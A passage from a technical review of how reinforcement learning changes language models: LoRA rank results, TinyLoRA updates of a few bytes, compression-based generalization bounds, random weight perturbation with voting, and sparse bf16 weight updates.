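| 8 | 22 million | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 32 | 87 million | 10.2 | 77.3% |
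| 64 | 174 million | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 9.7 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 18.0 | 2.3% |

Full training scored 77.3 per cent in the matching run. It averaged 73.2 per cent over three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so rank 1's two-point lead is too small to show that rank 1 is better.

The collapse cannot come from a lack of capacity, because the adapters that failed had over a hundred times as many parameters as the one that did best. Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but their recipe differed in several ways, including a separate learning rate for each setting. Kazakov and Javat used one recipe throughout and accept that tuning each rank could change the rank at which training collapses. Doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps made the collapse worse, with rank 64 falling to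 8.7 per cent. A second seed gave nearly the same result.

Outside mathematics, LoRA did worse than full training. On the Enigmata logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8 per cent and full training 19.1 per cent. QuanTA, an adapter with a different structure, scored 20.6 per cent. It has 35 million parameters to the rank-8 adapter's 22 million, but that is still under half a per cent of the model. Each result comes from a single run, and Kazakov and Javat did not try higher LoRA ranks on the puzzles, so it is unclear whether LoRA had too little capacity or trained badly.

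### Larger models

LoRA also works in reinforcement learning on far larger models, though direct comparisons with full training are scarce. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, used it on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent in 12 hours. The starting score is low for such a large model in 2026, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the test's format or length limit. LMSYS was demonstrating its software and gives no result for full training.

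*SRPO* (2026) compares low-rank adapters with full training, using a method in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and then learns from the improved ones. On AIME 2024, a rank-128 adapter scored 97.8 per cent as high as full training. Full training scored 73.3 per cent, so the gap is about half a question out of 30. The method gives the model more feedback than a single verdict, so the result does not directly test the one-bit argument.

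Neither study tests Thinking Machines' prediction that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That run used millions of rollouts, so it would be a harder test of small adapters than the short runs on small models.

### What equal scores imply

When a rank-1 adapter matches full training, it has enough capacity for that gain on that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because a bad learning rate can also stop an adapter from learning. An adapter that lacks capacity should behave like the low-rank adapters in Thinking Machines' supervised runs, which kept up at first but fell behind as they trained on more data, even at their best learning rates. None of the studies in which small adapters failed at reinforcement learning demonstrates this pattern.

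A match also doesn't show how many directions full training uses. In the experiments by Kazakov and Javat, the rank-32 adapter spread its update over about ten directions on average but scored no better than the rank-1 adapter. An adapter may use extra directions because they are available, even if the task doesn't need them. Full training could likewise produce an update of much higher rank, and cutting that update down to rank 1 might destroy the gain.

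Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Two models that each solve 375 of 500 problems could have as few as 250 solved problems in common. Thinking Machines found similar learning curves, response lengths and reasoning habits, which makes such a large difference less likely. However, they did not compare the answers problem by problem, or compare the weight changes.

An adapter that matches full training may have used only part of its capacity. To find out whether the gain requires close to 3 million parameters, researchers have had to train adapters with far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter has.

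## Updates of a few bytes

In February 2026, Morris and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 91 per cent on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in bf16. Other researchers have since stored most of the gains from a reinforcement-learning run in less than a kilobyte, or achieved results comparable to GRPO's with random weight changes that can be identified with a few hundred bits. Reconstructing the trained model from any of these short descriptions also requires the base model.

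### How TinyLoRA gets below rank 1

A rank-1 LoRA adapter learns two vectors for every weight matrix, so the model's width limits how small the adapter can be. Morris and colleagues introduced TinyLoRA, which takes its directions from the frozen weights instead of learning them.

It starts with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

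Each piece acts on an input in the same way as a rank-1 adapter, with input direction $v_i$, output direction $u_i$ and the singular value $\sigma_i$ as its size. An earlier method called LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ largest pieces and trains a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that mixes them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the $r$ output and input directions, and $\Sigma$ has the $r$ singular values on its diagonal. Anyone with the base model can recompute all three, so training only has to supply $R$, which is one number per weight matrix when $r=1$.

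TinyLoRA builds $R$ out of fixed random matrices $P_1,\dots,P_q$ and trains only their multipliers $z_1,\dots,z_q$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{q} z_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Morris and colleagues used $r=2$ in their main experiments because larger values made the results worse. Suppose there is one multiplier, $z_1 = 0.1$, and the first column of $P_1$ is 0.5 and 2. The original matrix turns an input of length 1 along the first input direction into an output of length $\sigma_1$ along the first output direction. The adapter adds $0.05\,\sigma_1$ along that output direction and $0.2\,\sigma_2$ along the second output direction. Training can enlarge, shrink or reverse the two additions together, but it can't change their ratio.

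Several matrices can also share the same multipliers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so one multiplier per matrix makes 196 parameters. With 13 parameters, each one controls about 15 matrices, and training can change the weights only by combining 13 directions fixed before it starts. If all 196 matrices share one multiplier, training can only move the weights along a single line.

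### Thirteen numbers on GSM8K

Morris and colleagues trained on the 7,500 GSM8K problems for three epochs, with four rollouts per problem. At each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds, and kept the best rate. The 90,000 rollouts could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, but an adapter of 13 numbers at 16 bits each can store at most 208 bits.

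The table shows the GSM8K scores they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Training a single number with reinforcement learning added about 4 points. SFT worked best with a million parameters or more.

This fits their hypothesis that SFT has to store incidental wording along with the useful steps. But SFT differed from RL in two ways, since it had no reward and it imitated reference answers that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues accept that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

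### Two scores for the untrained model

The 15-point gain from 13 numbers is measured from an untrained score of 76 per cent, given in the paper's text. In the paper's main results table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2 per cent before training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table lists 76.0 per cent as the score of the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

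The text may quote the wrong model's score, or the two experiments may have graded answers differently. Morris and colleagues trained the adapters in the table on harder competition-style problems with another prompt, and copied the scores for no training and full training from the SimpleRL project, whose recipe they followed. If 88.2 per cent is the right baseline for both experiments, updating 13 numbers with SFT made the model worse.

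The 3-billion-parameter model has a similar discrepancy. Morris and colleagues describe a test in which a tiny adapter raised its GSM8K score by more than 10 points to 70 per cent, so the model started below 60 per cent, well under the 76.0 per cent in the table. Gaps of this size could arise if the untrained model often misses the expected answer format, and training a few parameters might be enough to correct that. Morris and colleagues do not separate gains in format from gains in reasoning.

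### Larger gains on harder tests

The table also covers harder benchmarks, which leave more room for improvement than GSM8K. Averaged with GSM8K over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 40.3 per cent without training, 53.2 per cent with 196 trained numbers and 55.2 per cent with full training. The small adapter therefore keeps

$$\frac{53.2-40.3}{55.2-40.3} = \frac{12.9}{14.9} \approx 87\%$$

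of full training's gain. With 13 numbers it keeps 66 per cent. The next table gives the same calculation for three models. The last three columns show the share of the gain that adapters of different sizes keep.

| Model | Untrained | Full training | 1 number per matrix | 2 per matrix | 512 per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 48.0% | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 55.2% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
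| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | 29% | 70% | 80% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains the most from full training, and tiny adapters recover the smallest share of that gain. The adapter with 196 trained parameters scored slightly below the untrained model on MATH-500, at 62.0 against 63.6 per cent, so it may have trained badly. But training about 100,000 parameters still leaves a fifth of the gain unrecovered. In another study, training the same model on a single problem gave 87 per cent of the gain from training on 1,209. The two studies used different training data and benchmarks, but their results suggest that a model that needs very few problems may still need more than a few hundred trained parameters.

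These shares are approximate because the scores for no training and full training come from another team, which may have trained or graded differently. Any such difference would shift every figure in the last three columns. Much of the shortfall for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is on AIME 2024, where the model scored 30.0 per cent with an update of 100,352 numbers and 40.0 per cent with full training, a difference of three questions.

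Model size and family also affect how small an adapter can be. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95 per cent of their best GSM8K score, and the smallest adapters helped only the larger models. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks, but they did not test this.

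Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance on GSM8K. They barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, but reached 85 per cent with about 500, or one kilobyte. In a comparison of 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trained numbers each, Qwen averaged 74 per cent and Llama 60 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the pretraining data may explain the difference, and they cite evidence from Wu and colleagues that Qwen had already been trained on similar problems.

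They also caution that all their experiments are on mathematics, so the results may not carry over to science or creative writing. One explanation they offer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

### Writing the update down

The 13 numbers limit capacity before training starts. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues, working on generalization bounds, measured a description length after training. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and produced a compact update in three stages.

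First, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning and used the resulting model as the teacher. Next, they gave a fresh copy of the base model, the student, a TinyLoRA adapter with 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, 3,984 in all. They trained the student on its own rollouts to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded each number in the TinyLoRA adapter to one of five values.

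Five equally common values would take 2.32 bits per number. In the mathematics adapter, some values were more common than others, so a code that uses fewer bits for common values needed about 1.9 bits per number. The whole list took 7,642 bits. Recording the five values themselves took another 80 bits, and recording how many values were used for rounding took 4, for a total of 7,726 bits, or just under a kilobyte. In the programming adapter, more than 80 per cent of the numbers were close to zero, and the total was 3,426 bits. An adapter for general knowledge took 3,710 bits, and one for writing database queries took 7,987.

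The students kept between 84 and 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. The share they kept of the teachers' improvement over the base model would be lower. If a base model scores 50 per cent, the teacher 60 and the student 54, the student has kept 90 per cent of the teacher's accuracy but only 40 per cent of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also trained TinyLoRA adapters with reinforcement learning and no teacher. On mathematics, the distilled students earned rewards about 10 per cent higher on average than these adapters for the same number of steps. A small adapter can therefore hold a better update than the one reinforcement learning finds. The teacher helps because it gives the student feedback on every token, which also means that the one-bit limit on each reward does not apply to the student's training.

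### Why a short description limits overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training problems than on new ones of the same kind. Few updates have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training problems by luck. Using an update with a short description therefore limits overfitting.

Imagine a list of every update that someone could write down in $C$ bits. It has at most $2^C$ entries. Now take one entry, chosen before anyone has seen the training problems, and test it on $m$ problems drawn at random. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its score on those problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. The probability that any entry on the list gets that lucky is at most $2^C$ times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

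$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability $1-\delta$, no update on the list overfits by more than $t$, so the bound holds however training chooses an update from the list, even with the help of a much larger teacher.

Zhu and colleagues used 456,285 mathematics problems. With $C = 7{,}726$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula allows overfitting of up to 7.7 percentage points. With only 10,000 problems, it would allow 52 points, which is almost useless. An uncompressed adapter of 3 million bf16 numbers would need 48 million bits. Even with all 456,285 problems, the formula would then allow about 600 points, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can't be wrong by more than 100 points.

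The full theorem allows for descriptions of different lengths and adds small terms to account for random sampling. Across the four subjects, the accuracy it guaranteed on new problems was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

The formula also applies to the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained, if they fixed the random matrices in advance. With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, it gives a bound of 9.9 points. A gain of 15 points on the training problems would therefore guarantee some real improvement, but a gain of 3.6 points would not.

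The argument holds only if the list exists before anyone draws the problems, and every entry on the list includes the base model. This condition may not be met here, because the mathematics problems come from NuminaMath, which was published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in 2026. If the base model's pretraining data included some of the problems, its accuracy on them could be higher than on new ones, and the formula does not account for that. The guarantee also covers only the students, since the teachers' updates are far too long.

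Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other subjects, using a separate guarantee that doesn't depend on description length. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 25.9 points above the base model's. Mathematics training is unlikely to have taught it that many facts. The checker accepted only answers inside `\boxed{}`, so part of the improvement may come from learning to use that format.

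### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and looked for useful updates by guessing. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 altered copies of a model by adding random noise to every weight:

$$\theta_i = \theta + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon(s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the base model's weights, $s_i$ is the random seed that determines the noise $\varepsilon$, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the noise, between 0.001 and 0.003. The method scores every copy on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. For each new question, it uses the most common answer among those 50 copies.

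The table compares RandOpt with GRPO at equal training compute, with scores in per cent. The chemistry task is to classify reactions.

| Model | Task | Untrained | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 58.6 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Chemistry | 38.5 | 49.7 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 47.0 | 45.1 | 59.5 |
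| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Chemistry | 27.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

The comparison favours RandOpt, which gets 50 attempts at each question while the GRPO model gets one. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, Gan and Isola also tested the GRPO model with voting over 50 attempts. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 68.5 per cent with a single attempt to about 79 per cent. RandOpt does much worse if it keeps only its best copy, though it still beats the untrained model. GRPO may also have been badly tuned, since it lowered Llama's score on MATH-500.

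As with the toy update whose signs came from a seed, anyone with the base model and the generator can rebuild an altered copy from its place in the list of 5,000. Naming one copy takes $\log_2 5000 \approx 12.3$ bits. Naming $K$ copies out of $N$ takes at most $K\log_2 N$ bits, which is 614 bits for 50 copies. The order of the copies doesn't matter when they vote, so about 400 bits are enough. Scoring 5,000 copies on 200 problems produces a million scores, but RandOpt keeps only the choice of 50 copies.

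Guessing can work only if useful changes are common near the base model's weights. Gan and Isola tested this by making 500 random changes to Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes. None of the altered copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model did as well on GSM8K as the original, but 64 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter copies did at least as well. Changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so Gan and Isola call the altered copies specialists. They suggest that the abundance of useful changes may partly explain the gains from random rewards. If most small changes to a model help with a task, an update in an arbitrary direction often will too.

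Some of the specialists mainly improve formatting. In one RandOpt run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the vote answered 86.7 per cent of the GSM8K test questions correctly. For 19.0 per cent of the questions, the original model had also found the right answer but had written it in a form that the checker rejected. For another 12.3 per cent, the original model's answer was wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56 per cent under the strict checker, although the main results give it 79.8 per cent. The baseline of a small Qwen model on GSM8K also differs by about 20 points between parts of the TinyLoRA paper.

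### The same gains from a frozen model

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains from random weight changes but disputed the explanation for them (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). They showed that random changes to one layer recover much of the gain. They then experimented without changing any weights.

In this version, each voter gets a random list of biases, one for every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the program adds these biases to the frozen model's token scores and picks the token with the highest total. One voter's biases might slightly raise the score of "so" relative to "therefore" in every answer. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt. Dufour and colleagues also tested plain voting, in which the untrained model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, without selection. The table shows their results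 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Task | Single answer | Plain voting | Random weight changes | Random token biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 |

The researchers chose the 50 weight changes from 5,000 candidates and the 50 sets of biases from 1,000. When both methods used 5,000 candidates, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

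Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers and voting explain most of the gain on strong models. Plain voting doesn't use an answer key, so that part of the gain takes no bits from the checker. Gan and Isola's voting baseline raised one model's MATH-500 score by less than one point. Dufour and colleagues allowed longer answers and fixed the sampling temperature at 0.7, and their plain voting raised the same model's score by 14.4 points.

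Selection still matters for weaker models, whose typical answer is more often wrong. On Countdown, plain voting with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored at most 34.3 per cent, while selected copies with random weight changes scored 37.4 per cent. On the chemistry task, plain voting scored at most 6.9 per cent and the selected copies scored 24.9 per cent, but the copies did not understand chemistry any better. They answered 76 per cent of the questions with the most common reaction class, which would have scored 31.9 per cent if given every time.

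Dufour and colleagues also explain why weight changes and token biases act so similarly. A small change to the weights shifts the scores of the tokens, and for very small changes the shift is approximately proportional to the change. This approximation correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of the changes in the model's top choice of token at a noise size of 0.001, but fewer than half at 0.004. The experiments do not rule out useful specialists near a model's weights. They also included no model larger than 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found helpful changes to be most common at 32 billion.

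### What the decoder already has

The figures of 208, 7,726 and 400 bits all exclude the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.6 billion weights, or about 122 billion bits in a 16-bit format. The decoder already has these weights and uses them to interpret the message. A short message can specify very elaborate behaviour if the base model already contains it, just as a page number can specify a proof to someone who owns the book.

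TinyLoRA relies directly on the pretrained model, because it builds every change from the model's own largest singular directions. Random search also depends on pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to networks without it, the scores stayed near zero at every size. A bit count therefore measures the change from a particular base model to a particular trained model, and the same final behaviour could take far more bits to reach from a weaker base. This may be why larger models need fewer trained numbers, though Morris and colleagues did not test that explanation.

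The counts also leave out the computation needed to find the update. Each run that trained the 13 numbers used 90,000 rollouts, and the 7,726-bit adapter required a teacher model already trained with reinforcement learning.

A short update can work without being the one that ordinary reinforcement learning finds. TinyLoRA lets training move the weights only in directions that the researchers fixed beforehand. Training with all 7.6 billion weights free to change will almost certainly produce a different update, even if the scores are the same. Zhu and colleagues trained new adapters to imitate their teachers' behaviour rather than compressing the teachers' weight changes, and the teachers' own adapters took on average about 15,000 times as many bits to describe as the new ones. To study the updates that ordinary training produces, researchers have to compare a model's weights before and after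 training.

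## Sparse weight changes and the effect of number precision

Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight in a model, but it often leaves most of the stored weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported this in models from several developers and concluded that the training works by changing a small part of the network. Later studies traced much of the effect to rounding in bf16.

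### Counting changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same, in published models. They treated two bf16 values as equal if the values differed by at most 0.00001.

Across ten models and seven training algorithms, training left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged. Some of the algorithms, such as DPO, learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and are not RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RLVR, kept 86.0 per cent of its weights unchanged. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

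The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices in similar proportions. Only the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the model's internal activations, hardly changed. On average, the changes to the matrices had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the highest possible rank. A sparse update can easily have a high rank. For example, an update that changes only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters 0.02 per cent of its weights but has full rank.

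A fixed tolerance can miss real changes in small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 value is identical before and after training. By this test, 36 to 92 per cent of weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent under SFT. The table shows some of the paper's results.

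| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

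The Qwen3-14B pair is the fairest comparison, because the two trained models started from the same weights and did about equally well in mathematics.

### Training the subnetwork alone

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change is enough. They first trained a model normally and recorded which weights changed. They then trained the same base model again with the same data and settings, but froze the weights that had not changed in the first run. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards individual reasoning steps as well as final answers.

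Training only the subnetwork worked about as well as training all the weights. With PRIME, the model trained this way scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 per cent for full training. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 per cent over five tests, compared with 40.3 per cent. These differences are small enough that they could be noise.

The final weights were also similar. The two trained models had the same value for 90.5 per cent of weights with PRIME and 94.0 per cent with DPO, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two runs produced nearly identical models. Most of this agreement comes from weights that neither run changed. About 80 per cent of the weights lay outside the PRIME subnetwork, so they kept their original values in both models. The other 10.5 points of agreement come from the 20 per cent of weights that both runs trained, so only about half of those ended up the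 same.

At the higher tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This is weak evidence, because two quite different updates could both pass this test. A weight that moves 0.000003 per step needs more than 30 steps in the same direction to change by 0.0001.

The experiment also needs a complete training run to identify the subnetwork. It shows that the weights outside the subnetwork did not have to change, but not how to identify them before training.

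### A step that vanishes on rounding

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of about 0.01, a typical size, lies between 1/128 (0.0078) and 1/64 (0.0156), where neighbouring values are 0.0078/128, or about 0.000061, apart.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.010010, which is one of these values. The next value up is 0.010071, and the midpoint between them is 0.010040. A training step of 0.000003 moves the weight to 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010. After ten steps in the same direction, the weight is just short of the midpoint. The eleventh step moves it past the midpoint, and the stored value changes to 0.010071.

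Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in fp32, where neighbouring values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart, so the small steps can add up. The software updates this copy and rounds it to bf16 whenever it runs the model. If it kept only the bf16 copy, rounding would erase every one of these steps.

A step of 0.000003 is typical because of Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam changes a weight by

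$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about $\eta$ whether the gradient is large or small.

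Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used this to predict how many weights a single step can visibly change. The distance from a bf16 value to the midpoint is roughly $|w|/256$, so a step of size $\eta$ is likely to change the stored value only if

$$|w| < 256\,\eta$$

At a learning rate of 0.000003, this limit is 0.00077. In the five models examined, 95 to 98 per cent of the weights were larger than this.

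They then trained these models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on MATH with GRPO. After each step, about 99 per cent of the bf16 weights were unchanged, even though about 99 per cent of the gradients were nonzero. The nonzero gradients contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' inference that training never touches most of the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity disappeared when both the stored weights and the computation were in fp32.

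*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats within a single GRPO run of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Large training systems often generate rollouts on separate machines, which need regular copies of the new weights. The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same from one copy to the next.

| Number format | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.54% |
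| fp16 | 97.57% |
| bf16 | 99.39% |
| fp8 | 99.93% |

fp16 is also a 16-bit format, but its values are more closely spaced than those of bf16, so it hides fewer changes. fp8 has only eight bits and hides more. The bf16 figure was between 99.3 and 99.4 per cent in all five kinds of reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues tried, and at least 98 per cent in models of 8 to 671 billion parameters.

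When the trained model runs in bf16, each weight that still rounds to its original bf16 value is the same as before training, and any difference left in the fp32 copy doesn't affect the output. But the number of unchanged bf16 weights is a poor measure of how many weights training changed at higher precision.

### One step and a whole run

The figures of around 99 per cent cover one step or a few, while the 36 to 92 per cent in *The Path Not Taken* covers whole runs. If every step changed 1 per cent of the weights, chosen at random each time, only 37 per cent would have their original values after 100 steps, and only 2 per cent after 400. Real runs leave far more weights unchanged, partly because the same ones keep changing. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth synchronisation, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed at an earlier one. Weights can also return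 to their original values.

Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so a weight can stay near its starting point for a long time. Suppose each step moves a weight of 0.01 up or down by the learning rate $\eta$, with equal probability. After $T$ steps, its typical distance from the start is $\eta\sqrt{T}$. Its bf16 value is unchanged if its actual distance is less than 0.0000305, and the table gives the approximate probability that this happens.

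| Learning rate | Steps | Typical distance | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 400 | 0.00002 | 87% |
| 0.000001 | 3,000 | 0.000055 | 42% |
| 0.00001 | 400 | 0.0002 | 12% |

These chances are close to the measured shares. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning in *The Path Not Taken*, 36.3 and 38.4 per cent, come from the ProRL models, whose training was unusually long, at more than 3,000 steps. The match is partly luck, because real weights vary in size and real steps are not coin flips. Still, the calculation shows that rounding and noisy steps can leave a large share of weights unchanged even if training does not favour particular weights.

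Zhu and colleagues argue that precision amplifies the sparsity but does not cause it. They reason that because the fp32 copy accumulates small steps, weights can stay unchanged over a long run only if training consistently favours other weights. The coin-flip calculation shows that this doesn't follow. Evidence for such a preference has to come from the location of the changes rather than their number.

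The result also depends on what counts as a change. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By this test, 0.00 per cent of weights changed in a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full training and in a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with LoRA. Verma concludes that the update consists of many tiny shifts and that no separate subnetwork exists.

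If a matrix's weights have a standard deviation of 0.015, this cut-off is 0.00015. That is 15 times the tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used, and about five times the distance needed to change a bf16 weight near 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight that moved in the same direction for 150 steps would only just reach it. The measurement shows that individual changes are small, but it cannot show whether they are concentrated in certain weights.

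### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning usually uses a lower learning rate than SFT, which could explain most of the difference in sparsity. In the coin-flip calculation, raising the rate tenfold reduces the chance that a weight stays unchanged from 87 to 12 per cent, a drop about as large as the gap in sparsity between the two kinds of training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

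In practice, developers can't raise the learning rate very far. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Small steps are therefore part of how reinforcement learning currently works, but their size doesn't show how much information the rewards provide.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity to training on text similar to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, and a version that repeatedly collected new answers left 69.4 per cent unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. If these results hold, the sparsity does not depend on a reward in the update rule. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference (68.8 per cent of weights were unchanged without it and 69.8 per cent with it).

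One proposed explanation for the sparse changes is that a model needs little change to fit text to which it already assigns high probability. With the Adam optimizer, however, small gradients do not by themselves lead to small steps. For the explanation to hold, training on the model's own text would have to make successive gradients point in less consistent directions, so that the steps cancel more often.

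Both explanations could be right, and comparing the published models does not distinguish between them. Different teams trained many of these models, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that the exact settings are not always available. Even the two Qwen3-14B models are matched only on starting weights and mathematics scores. A fair test would train the same starting model with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, then compare the weights in both fp32 and bf16.

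### Where the changes fall

Separate runs tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with DPO, varying only the random seed, and each run changed 36.7 per cent of the weights. About 60 per cent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. They also compared a DPO model with a PRIME model trained on different data. Of the weights changed by DPO, 59.1 per cent had also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 per cent expected by chance.

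Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. The changed weights were concentrated in certain rows and columns, which formed visible stripes in the matrices.

Rounding may explain part of this overlap. Small weights change their bf16 value more easily, and every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance.

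Their own explanation starts from the limited change in the model's behaviour at each step. If a step $\Delta$ may change the token probabilities by at most $K$, measured as KL divergence, then for small steps

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \lesssim K$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the token probabilities respond to a change in the weights. A large move is possible only in directions where the response is weak. Zhu and colleagues argue that the response is strongest along each matrix's main directions, the ones with the largest singular values, so reinforcement learning moves the weights mostly in other directions.

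Measuring $F$ directly would take too much computation, so they rebuilt each matrix from only the directions with the largest singular values and labeled the weights with the largest values in the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance. It also hardly rotated the main directions, while SFT rotated them much more.

Both findings could have simpler explanations. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a bigger update before its bf16 value changes. Smaller updates also rotate the main directions less, regardless of the update's direction.

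Zhu and colleagues tested whether the structure of the pretrained matrices determines where changes occur by scrambling two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that left the model's output the same. The weights that changed then overlapped with those in an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict in the scrambled layers, but the overlap remained high in the others. But rotation, one of the scrambling methods, replaces each weight with a mixture of several, so it also changes which weights are small enough for their changes to survive rounding.

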